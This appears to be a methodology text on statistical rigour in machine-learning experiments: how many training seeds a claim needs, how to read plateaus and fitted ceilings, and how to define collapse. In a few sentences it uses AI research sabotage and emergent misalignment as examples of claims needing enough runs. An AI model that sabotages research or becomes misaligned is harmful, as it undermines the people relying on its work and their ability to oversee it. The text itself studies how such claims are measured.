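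PolyPythias is a public collection of small language models trained with different seeds. Some of its models were meant to separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them and suggested that data order might matter somewhat more. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) then checked the earliest saved versions and found that the models meant to have new initial weights had the same weights and data order as the original, so they can't show what new initial weights do. Yet by the end of training, some much smaller disturbance had moved them about as far from the original as the models with a different data order.

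The same seed and code can give different results on different hardware. When *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) repeated one configuration on another type of chip, several scores on a scale from 0 to 1 moved by up to 0.21. A team should therefore record the hardware. It should also compare the initial weights and first batches of data across runs to confirm that the seeds changed what they were supposed to.

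### Counting runs instead of answers

What counts as an independent trial depends on what the claim covers. The claim that a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 sabotages research in fewer than 1% of scenarios is about one finished model, so each scenario is a trial and no retraining is needed. If the claim is that a fine-tuning recipe doesn't cause sabotage, each model trained with that recipe is a trial.

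Schreiber and Goldstein collected more than a million responses, but their main result for each open model is based on two training seeds. Collecting more responses from the same trained models would make the estimates for those models more precise, but it wouldn't show what a third seed would produce.

Suppose a team trains n models and takes m samples from each. Let ρ be the correlation between samples from the same run, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between runs. The samples are then worth

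nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. This is the correction for prompts that share a template, with runs in place of templates. Three runs of 200 samples with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 600/60.7, or about ten independent observations. Taking 2,000 samples from each run would hardly help, because the number can never exceed n/ρ, which is 10 here. Spreading the original 600 samples over ten runs would make them worth about 32.

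The correlation can be much higher. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained small models on made-up statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned them on a new geometric task. They fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each. Differences between the pretrained models accounted for 89.9% of the variance, so the 98 fine-tuned models gave only about as much information as 8 independent ones. The seven ranged from the best to the worst, so this share is probably higher than for seven models picked at random.

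A few runs also give a poor estimate of ρ itself. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated AI agents that write notes and later rely on them, using the same seeds for five language models. The seed seemed to account for 2% of the variance with three seeds, but 68.8% with nine. At 68.8%, five runs that share a seed provide as much evidence as 1.33 independent runs, so a team that trusted the 2% estimate would have believed it had about three and a half times as much evidence as it did.

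### How much results vary

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues urged researchers who could do only a few runs to report intervals and distributions of scores instead of single averages. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 2,100 times and also found substantial differences between seeds, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts.

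The size of the variation depends heavily on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The tasks came from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard tests of language understanding. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.07 points for recognising duplicate questions and 18.2 points for a small task on whether one sentence follows from another.

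A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation was only 0.24 points, but two runs typically disagreed on about 5% of the questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in pretraining, based on ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Accuracy was mostly consistent, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

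*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares next-word predictions across five PolyPythias seeds at each model size. The predictions first became more alike as the models learned how common each word is, then diverged as they learned to use context. The larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models' never did. For rare words, predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start, even though every model kept getting better at prediction. A claim about behaviour in unusual situations may therefore need more seeds than a claim about average performance.

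The choice of seed can change a model's score more than the variables under study. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training data and recipes. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

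Other measurements from the same three runs varied by very different amounts. The models always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A team therefore has to measure how much the metric in its own claim varies.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also drew a conclusion that their measurements don't support. They trained one model on the examples with the best-structured reasoning and another on the same number of examples chosen at random. The models scored 69.5 and 69.0, and they reported that selecting data "does nothing". But if single runs vary with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 6.2 points, so the result is compatible with selection either raising or lowering the score by a large amount.

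### How many seeds a null result needs

Suppose a team wants to show that two training methods give results equivalent to within 2 points, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. With n runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is 3√(2/n), which is 2.45 for three runs. Because six runs in total give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the multiplier in the TOST condition rises from 1.645 to 2.13. The 90% interval is then the observed difference plus or minus 5.2 points, which is far too wide to fit inside the 2-point margin.

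If the observed standard deviation is 3, fourteen runs per method are the fewest that can pass. They give an interval of ±1.93, which fits only if the observed difference is almost exactly zero. Even if the methods are truly equal, a team that plans for fourteen runs will pass only about one time in ten. For an 80% chance of passing, the number of runs per method is roughly

n = 17.1 × σ² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the margin. Here that gives about 39. If the true difference is 1 point, still well within the margin, the team needs about 112.

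Showing that a small gain is real takes almost as many runs. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) works through an example with a standard deviation of 5 points, where showing a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44 and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Verma applied this standard to earlier claims in the same project and retracted one, based on a single seed, that compressing a model to four bits per weight did not reduce its quality.

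The standard deviation in these calculations has to be measured across separate training runs. As Verma points out, the variation between saved versions of one run, or between test questions, is a different quantity.

Estimating the standard deviation from a few runs is risky too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it at 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Because the number of runs needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, the two ends of that interval imply run counts that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. A team can register a first batch of runs to estimate the standard deviation, then fix the final number of runs before it looks at the difference between methods.

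Running both methods with the same seeds can reduce the number of seeds needed, because comparing the results seed by seed cancels some of the random variation. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning methods this way on a small model, using three shared seeds. The gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The 90% interval around the average gain is about ±0.3 points, but ignoring the pairing would widen it to about ±0.9.

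Pairing doesn't always help this much. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026), it reduced the standard deviation by about 30%, which would roughly halve the number of seeds needed in a large study. With only three seeds, the advantage almost disappears because the team estimates the noise from three differences instead of six separate scores. The paper found no significant change in overall prediction error, but it reported the smallest change that three seeds could have detected. For the smaller model, this was 3.85 on a measure where the model scored about 39.5, so a change of nearly 10% might have gone unnoticed.

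Results from a few seeds can still be informative when they agree and the effect is large. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tested a new reinforcement learning method on competition maths with three seeds. On the seed used for the main results, the method improved single-answer accuracy by 1 point, but on the other two it lowered accuracy by 0.1 and 0.5 points. When the model had 256 attempts at each problem, the share it solved at least once rose on all three seeds, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. The 90% interval is −1.2 to 1.4 points for the change in single-answer accuracy and 1.6 to 5.1 points for the gain with 256 attempts. The data therefore support a gain with many attempts, but they don't show that the method leaves single-answer accuracy unchanged.

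### Effects that appear in only some runs

The calculations above treat scores as scattered around one typical value. Sometimes the runs fall into two groups instead, and the average describes neither.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition with hundreds of seeds and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many model sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others failed almost completely. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained one model of each size could have seen a sudden jump in performance and wrongly concluded that smaller models can't learn the skill.

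Zhao and colleagues also measured the models' errors on a continuous scale, and the runs still formed two groups, so the split doesn't simply reflect a harsh pass-or-fail score.

If a fraction q of training runs shows an effect, the probability that n runs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. When a fifth of runs show the effect, three seeds miss it 51% of the time and fourteen miss it 4% of the time. If none of the runs shows the effect, three runs rule out only rates above 63% at 95% confidence, while fourteen rule out rates above 19%.

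Schreiber and Goldstein found no emergent misalignment with either seed in seven models, but this is weak evidence that those models are immune. If a fifth of a model's training runs produced misalignment, two runs would both lack it 64% of the time. The same problem weakens their conclusion that only models above 200 billion parameters show the effect consistently, which they define as a significant result with both seeds. A smaller model that became misaligned in half of all runs would meet that definition only a quarter of the time, even if the test detected every misaligned model.

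Detecting rarer outcomes takes far more runs. Yang and Park pretrained 278 models that differed only in their seeds and had nearly the same prediction error. After fine-tuning, the models' accuracy on a new kind of problem ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 models scored at least 0.30. Three pretraining runs would miss this group 85% of the time, and it would take 54 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Choosing the models with the lowest prediction error wouldn't have helped much, since only 2 of the best 27 by that measure belonged to the group.

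An equivalence test on averages can pass even when some runs go badly wrong. Suppose a new training method makes no difference in four runs out of five but lowers a safety score by 10 points in the fifth, so the average falls by 2 points. With a margin of 3 points and enough seeds, the team would correctly conclude that the averages are equivalent, yet a developer who used the method once would have a 20% chance of getting a model that scores 10 points lower.

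Readers can spot this only if the team publishes the result of every run, preferably as a plot with one point per seed. A mean and standard deviation can hide the pattern. On the sentence task in Zhou, Savova and Wang's study, the mean was 69.6% and the standard deviation was 18.2 points. Three runs at about 84.5% and two at about 47% would produce those figures. This is plausible because guessing scores about 50% and another version of the same task averaged 84%, but readers can't confirm it from the mean and standard deviation alone.

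The team also shouldn't discard a failed run unless a rule it set in advance allows it. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), one of ten fine-tuned classifiers missed every positive case in one dataset. The team can exclude such runs under a registered definition of success if its claim is about how well the method works when training succeeds, as long as it reports how many runs failed. If the claim is about what happens when someone uses the method, the team must include the failed runs.

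Adding seeds can even change how methods or models rank. In Chen and colleagues' simulation of agents with notes, the rate at which models copied false notes early on had a correlation of 0.98 with how often false notes took over, based on three seeds. With 44 seeds, the correlation fell to between 0.31 and 0.80, depending on how they measured it.

### When a large run can happen only once

Few teams can afford to pretrain a large model even three times, so they have to look for evidence elsewhere.

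Many runs of a small model can show whether outcomes form two groups and roughly how often each occurs. But the pattern may appear or disappear as models get larger. In PolyPythias, the only two runs with unusual accuracy were among the ten at the largest size, so studying only the smaller sizes would have missed them. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on one mixture of data, the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into runs that could answer multiple-choice questions and runs that couldn't, while all 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model could. Results from small models are more convincing if the team tries several sizes and finds a steady trend.

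Alternatively, the team can repeat only the later stages of training. In the Qwen2.5 test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values 80 times and continued training each copy. Repeats like these can support a claim about what happens when people fine-tune a particular pretrained model. They can't show what would have happened with a different pretraining run, and in Yang and Park's experiment most of the variation came from pretraining.

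A third option is to estimate the variation from a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. They compared the variation between these models with the variation among the last saved versions of a single run. Benchmarks that were noisy by one measure tended to be noisy by the other, with R² values of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. A team can therefore identify benchmarks that are likely to be noisy without any extra training.

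But a strong correlation doesn't mean that the two standard deviations are equal, so the team can't simply use the single-run figure to calculate how many seeds it needs. The last versions of the model from one run also share a training history, so if that run is in the group without the effect, all of them will probably lack it.

Borrowing a standard deviation from a different project is riskier still. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises against it because the variation depends on the model, the tasks and the testing setup together. Verma's standard deviation of 5 points and the 0.4 to 0.6 points in *The Illusion of Diversity* both come from reinforcement learning on language models. Part of the gap is probably because the second figure describes an average over six benchmarks with 32 answers per problem. A tenfold difference in standard deviation means a hundredfold difference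 in the number of seeds needed.

A team with enough compute for a few extra runs should use them on the comparison that matters most. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used one run for most configurations, because its main experiments with 3-billion-parameter models alone took about a trillion tokens. It ran three seeds for the configuration its conclusions depended on most. The main benefit held, but a smaller effect on recalling exact text reversed on one of the three seeds, so the paper based its explanation of that effect on a wider set of comparisons.

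When none of this is possible, the team can narrow the claim to the model it has. This may be all a developer needs, because it will release only that model. With enough test scenarios, the team can then defend the claim "this model does not show the effect", but not "this training method does not cause the effect". Verma also accepts a single seed for certain measurements, such as how much a technique speeds up a model, if many prompts and settings give nearly the same result. This reasoning doesn't apply to a small change in accuracy or to a claim that training is stable.

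### What more seeds cannot reveal

Runs with different seeds normally use the same code, data and metric, so an error in any of these will produce the same wrong answer each time. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, the 40 training runs on public maths problems agreed closely because they shared a scoring program that couldn't detect the effect.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a similar error. All 12 of their fine-tuned models seemed to have lost some common sense, scoring an average of 3.0 points lower. This looked like the well-known problem of models forgetting old skills as they learn new ones. When they put the same questions in a format that restricted how the models could answer, the fall became a gain of 1.7 points. The models had kept the ability, but the original format had hidden it, and a thirteenth model tested in that format would have shown the same false loss.

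Agreement between copies can also be misleading in software tests. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved the state of a simulated task partway through and restored it five times, using a fixed program in place of an AI agent. The five copies from each of 24 saved states behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state omitted the position in the stream of random numbers, so every copy restarted from the same wrong position. Comparing the copies with the original run exposed the error, and saving the position fixed it.

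A team can catch some shared errors by changing more than the seed. It can give each run a different sample of the training data, and test each model with several wordings of the questions and more than one grader. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends varying such details deliberately, since a result from one arbitrary setup can look very precise and still depend on that setup. Most of these changes take few resources compared with training, but they won't expose a mistake in code that every run still uses.

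## Showing that a metric has levelled off

Repeating a run across seeds and setups shows how well a method does at the end of training, but not whether more training would improve it. Many boundary claims are about an asymptote, the level a metric approaches as some resource grows without limit. For example, a team might report that a training method levels off at 61% on a set of problems, or that a detector stops improving however much data it gets. Every experiment has a finite budget, so the team sees only part of the curve and has to argue for how the rest continues.

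A flat stretch at the end of the curve is weak evidence that the metric has reached its limit. The metric may still be rising too slowly to distinguish from noise, and small gains can add up over many doublings of the budget. A badly chosen setting may also be keeping it low.

### Naming what grows

The claim has to name the variable that goes to its limit, such as training time, compute, data, model size or the number of attempts at each problem (the k in pass@k). A metric can level off as one of these increases and still improve as another does. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, plot the prediction errors of the Pythia models, a public family of language models of different sizes. The small models level off as they train on more text, but the largest, with 12 billion parameters, keeps improving. The plateau is therefore a limit on what small models gain from more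 text.

Kim and colleagues found several limits for the same data. They restricted training to 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) and asked how low the prediction error could go with unlimited compute. With standard settings, the error eventually rose with model size, and was higher at 1.4 billion parameters than at 600 million. When the team greatly increased weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, the error fell steadily with model size and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43, so the earlier rise did not mark the limit of the data.

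The team then trained many models of 300 million parameters and averaged their predictions, instead of making one model larger. As the number of models grows, the error curve levels off at 3.34, or at 3.27 with settings chosen for a large group. Averaging just three models beat the first asymptote of 3.43. That asymptote was therefore a limit on making one model larger, and the same data could produce a lower error.

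The 3.43 estimate varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 3.43 and 3.34. The exact values are less certain, because Kim and colleagues estimated 3.43 by fitting a curve with three adjustable parameters to only four model sizes.

### Two curves with a limit

Researchers usually estimate an asymptote by fitting a formula to the measurements. For prediction error, the usual choice is a power law with a floor:

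L(X) = E + K × X^(−α).

Here X is the resource, E is the floor, K is the excess error above the floor when X = 1, and α sets how fast the excess shrinks. Halving the excess takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource, which is 4 times if α is 0.5 and about 10 times if α is 0.3. A score that rises towards a ceiling A follows the same curve upside down: R(C) = A − K × C^(−α), where C is compute.

Under this formula, a small slope is not enough to show that a metric has levelled off. Suppose the last doubling of compute raised a score by 0.01. Each further doubling adds 2^(−α) times as much as the one before, so the remaining gains add up to 0.01/(2^α − 1). For the same last measured gain, that total is 0.024 if α is 0.5, 0.043 if α is 0.3, and 0.14 if α is 0.1.

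For reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the score at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. When the compute C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid is almost the same as a power law with exponent B, so the two forms differ mainly in the early part of training.

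Some researchers instead fit a straight line to the score against the logarithm of compute, so that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Because the line has no ceiling, it can't hold indefinitely for a score that stops at 100%, but it may describe a limited range as well as the other two.

### The same data can fit different ceilings

Consider two power laws for a score, 0.60 − 0.30C^(−0.5) and 0.711 − 0.411C^(−0.3).

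| Compute C | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 0.415 |
| 10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 20 | 0.533 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.570 | 0.608 |
| 1,000 | 0.591 | 0.659 |
| No limit | 0.600 | 0.711 |

For C from 1 to 10, the curves differ by at most about 0.012. If a team tests a model on 1,000 problems with one answer each, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.016, so no single measurement in that range could distinguish the curves. Raising the second curve by 0.006 halves the largest gap. Yet one curve has a ceiling of 0.60 and the other has a ceiling of 0.71. Statisticians call such a ceiling weakly identified, because very different values fit the data almost equally well.

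Doubling the compute to 20 hardly helps to tell the curves apart, since the gap between them is still only 0.011. At 100 the gap is 0.038, which researchers could detect with a few careful runs.

The same thing happens with real data. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) studied how researchers fit power laws to the errors of increasingly large training runs. The standard program starts from many guesses, improves each one and returns the best fit it finds, but it doesn't show how much the other good fits differ from that one.

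Mlodozeniec and Frei instead divided the range of possible parameters into boxes. For each box, they calculated a limit on how well any curve in it could fit. They discarded the boxes that could not contain a nearly optimal curve and split the rest into smaller ones. This let them find the highest and lowest predictions among all the nearly optimal curves. On artificial data, two curves whose fit was within 1% of the best possible were extrapolated far beyond the range of the data, and they differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they predicted was needed to reach a certain error.

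They also searched four published sets of runs, including one from Meta's Llama 3, for curves that fitted at least as well as the standard program's answer. The disagreements ranged from 14-fold to 146-fold. Part of this came from poor fitting, because the standard answers were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible fit. But the artificial example shows that ambiguity can remain even when the fitting is nearly perfect. The range of good fits depends on how much worse than the best fit a curve is allowed to be, and it leaves out the variation between seeds, so it is not a confidence interval.

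Fixing the floor in advance can hide uncertainty about its value. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) fixed the floor at 1.55, then resampled its runs 1,500 times to get intervals for the other parameters. Raising the floor to 1.85 changed the exponent but had no meaningful effect on the other coefficients. The paper discloses this, but intervals calculated with a fixed floor can't include uncertainty about the floor.

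The choice of formula adds to the ambiguity. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, once on maths problems and once on a mix of maths and coding problems. They fitted a sigmoid and a straight line to the first 200 steps of each run, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then extended both runs to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The maths run stayed closer to the straight line, but the mixed run bent towards a plateau, as the sigmoid predicted. How well each formula fitted the first 200 steps gave little basis for predicting either result.

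In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve chess puzzles. They did not estimate a ceiling because most of their reinforcement learning runs ended well before the curve began to flatten. Instead, they fitted a straight line and used it to compare how fast the models were improving.

### A ceiling that belonged to the software

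Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public test of whether such ceilings can be predicted. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one AI chip) on reinforcement learning, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Every 100 steps, they measured the model's average success rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because early results often didn't follow the curve.

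"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" fitted a sigmoid to the first part of each training run and checked it against the rest. One set of experiments used the first 8,000 GPU-hours to predict the next 8,000, and the largest used the first 50,000 to predict the score at 100,000. The predictions were close for stable training recipes but failed for those that broke down, such as a version of GRPO that became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

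In the largest run, the estimated ceiling depended heavily on the formula. A power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered this to 0.74. A sigmoid gave 0.645 for both ranges and 0.655 when fitted to the whole run. The scores levelled off near 0.65, so the sigmoid estimated the ceiling more accurately.

The successful forecast is still weaker evidence about the ceiling than it seems. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The forecast rise was therefore at most 0.03, and a curve with a slightly higher ceiling would have given nearly the same score. The result is good evidence against rapid further improvement, but it can't determine the ceiling to two decimal places.

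To estimate the effect of chance, the team ran its final recipe three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way, and the team adopted 0.02 as its margin of error. That margin is a little too small for comparing two recipes with one run each. If the three ceilings were evenly spread over that range, their standard deviation would be 0.015 and the standard error of the difference between two runs would be 0.021. Two recipes with the same true ceiling would then appear to differ by more than 0.02 about a third of the time. Less stable recipes may vary more.

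One of the largest changes came from more precise arithmetic. In this kind of training, some chips generate answers while others update the model, and the two groups run different programs. Rounding differences make the programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and the training method depends on the ratio between those probabilities. When the team used 32-bit numbers to calculate the model's final layer in both programs, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

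A team that had stopped at 0.52 might have concluded that reinforcement learning could not improve this model any further, when rounding had caused the limit. Running more seeds would not have exposed the mistake, so even a stable ceiling may be caused by the implementation.

The effect also depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed the fix from their final recipe, the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model hardly changed, although a larger model did worse without it. Letting the model write longer answers raised the ceiling, and increasing the number of answers per training step from 768 to 2,048 raised it from 0.61 to 0.645. The larger model reached a ceiling of 0.71. A claim about the ceiling therefore has to specify the recipe, the number of answers per step, the answer length and the model size.

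Whether a plateau appears can depend on the test. In runs with fewer answers per step, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early, while the score on held-out training problems kept rising.

### Tuning and the floor

Poor tuning can hide or distort the whole curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the errors of models with up to 268 million. At each size, they tried many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best.

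With 4 configurations at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 the pattern was still too noisy to estimate reliably, and with 64 it was clear but imprecise. The fitted curve predicted the larger models accurately only with 256 configurations. How a model's parameters were counted, which researchers have often argued about, made little difference by comparison.

Small models need more tuning because fewer configurations work well for them. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the team's estimate of the best possible error, compared with 28.1% among models with 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include at least one good configuration 28% of the time for the small model and 73% of the time for the large one. If models of every size get the same modest amount of tuning, the small ones will usually look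 worse than they are, which changes the slope of the curve and therefore its floor.

The floor was hard to estimate even with thorough tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted several curves, each to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data, but their floors, which the paper calls irreducible error, varied widely. They concluded that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the curve has begun to flatten.

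This uncertainty affected a comparison of two places to put normalization layers, which rescale the activity inside a language model. At the sizes tested, putting them before each main layer ("pre-norm") scaled better than putting them after ("post-norm"). When each design was fitted with its own floor, the curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm. When the two shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both fits predicted the held-out size about equally well, so the data did not show which design would be better in the long run. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was better at the sizes they had measured and easier to tune.

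### Plateaus that ended

All of these curves assume that the metric changes smoothly, but in grokking, or delayed generalization, it jumps. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts, Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The networks soon memorized the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, they suddenly began to answer the new ones perfectly. A curve fitted to the test scores before the jump would have levelled off at chance.

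Something similar can happen in larger models. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used reinforcement learning to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs in an unfamiliar language. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test, the model made no progress, because it never produced one. When they rewarded it for each test passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, still writing almost no fully correct programs. After they returned to the strict reward, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct for about 450 more steps, and then the success rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

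The plateaus in this experiment had different causes. The first two ended only because the researchers changed the reward, and might never have ended in a longer run, while the last needed only more time. A team looking only at the score could not have told whether a plateau would end with more time or required a change to the reward.

The length of a plateau can depend on settings and on luck. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) derives a minimum length from a simplified account of how networks learn:

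(2/λ) × log(size of the weights after memorizing / size at which memorizing fails).

Here λ is the weight decay, and halving it doubles the minimum wait. In one experiment from *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), only one of five seeds generalized within 100,000 steps, so a team running three seeds could easily have seen only plateaus.

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, and it doesn't show that flat curves in large models usually end in a jump. But no curve fit can rule out a later jump, so a team that claims a plateau should report how long it trained the model. It can also train a few small models for ten or a hundred times longer than usual.

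It helps to track a second, more gradual measure, because the main score can look flat while the model is learning a good deal. Zhao and Ren give the example of a task with several steps, all of which must be right. With ten steps, raising the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 70% raises the chance of a fully correct answer only from 0.1% to 2.8%. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes another kind of hidden progress in a theoretical model of reinforcement learning. Practice on short problems continues to improve the model's internal features after its score on them has stopped rising, and this prepares it for longer problems on which it still scores close to zero.

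### A stopping procedure to register

A team that decides when to stop by looking at the curve will tend to stop during a flat stretch. It should therefore register the procedure before training. Suppose the team expects a ceiling near 0.61 and wants to claim that extra compute alone will not take the score above 0.65. It might register these conditions, with numbers that suit its own noise and purpose:

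1. Over the last two doublings of compute, the average gain per doubling is below 0.01, including the upper end of its 95% confidence interval.
2. Ceilings fitted to the first half, the first three quarters and the whole of the compute range lie within 0.02 of one another.
3. The team records a forecast and then extends the runs to four times the compute. The average score is within 0.01 of the forecast.
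4. The team fits a power law, a sigmoid and a straight line in the same way. Every curve that passes the third test has a ceiling below 0.65.
5. The team fits each of five seeds separately, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the average ceiling is below 0.65.

The slope bound mainly rules out runs that are still clearly improving. A metric that follows a power law with a small exponent could satisfy the bound and still improve a lot later, so the team also needs the other conditions.

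The second condition tests whether the ceiling stays the same when later points are added. If the score is really following a straight line, each new stretch of data will tend to raise the fitted ceiling. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) used a similar check on models that learn by solving problems they set themselves. It refitted its curves without the last 10%, 20% and 30% of the data, and again without a random half of the points. The ceiling varied by 1.1%, so the paper treats smaller differences between methods with caution. But this check reuses the same runs, so it can't replace a comparison across seeds.

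The team should make its forecast for a budget at which the competing curves give clearly different predictions. In the example of the two power laws, extending the runs from 10 to 20 would have taken a lot of resources and done little to show which ceiling was right, while extending them to 100 could have distinguished the two. If the curves still give similar predictions at the largest budget the team can run, the team can't claim to know the ceiling.

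The straight line has to fail the third test, because it has no ceiling. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) used this kind of test to choose between formulas, fitting them to smaller training runs and measuring their errors on larger ones. The formula with a floor predicted better than the one without. A team that picks a curve by this test should check the chosen curve on another, still larger run, since the first one influenced the choice.

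Multiple seeds matter for the last condition because all the points from a single run are affected by the same random seed. If the standard deviation of the ceiling between seeds is 0.015, five seeds give an interval of about ±0.019. With that interval, an average ceiling of 0.61 would meet the condition, but 0.64 would not.

The plan also needs a rule for runs that don't fit any of the curves. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used the sigmoid's ceiling for stable runs, but for unstable ones it used the highest score observed within the budget or before performance collapsed. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overestimate the model's usual performance, and it may underestimate what a stable run would reach. Comparing it with a fitted ceiling therefore means comparing two different quantities. A team could instead record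 unstable runs as having no asymptote and report how many there were.

If the runs meet every condition, the team can claim a ceiling for that recipe, model and metric. If the longer runs rise above 0.65, they refute the claim. Any other result is inconclusive, including a curve that looks flat but is compatible with a ceiling either above or below 0.65.

An inconclusive result can still support a narrower claim, such as "doubling the compute from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours raised the score by less than 0.03". The team can test this claim without choosing a formula or predicting anything beyond the data. This claim is often enough for a developer deciding whether to pay for the next doubling, provided the developer assumes that it will help no more than the last.

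## Showing that performance collapses

Some metrics drop instead of levelling off. A model that solves every small version of a puzzle may fail every large one, and a model trained to score well with an automated grader may eventually give worse answers. Researchers call many of these drops "collapse", which suggests that the model has broken down. But a harsh scoring rule or an impossible test question can produce the same drop.

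### What counts as a collapse

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) defines the point of collapse as the difficulty level at which accuracy falls most steeply. Every falling curve has a steepest point, so a model whose accuracy drifts from 90% to 80% would also count as collapsing under this definition. A team needs a definition that excludes some declines, and should register it before the test.

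If the test is a puzzle of increasing size, the team might require the success rate to fall from above 80% to below 10% and to stay below 10% at the next three sizes. The rate has to stay low because a larger puzzle is sometimes easier, and because performance can dip during a training run and then recover. The fall should also recur across training seeds. If the claim is about a finished model, the fall should instead recur across repeated attempts and, where possible, across different puzzles of the same size. It should also appear on a metric that gives partial credit, as well as on a pass-or-fail one.

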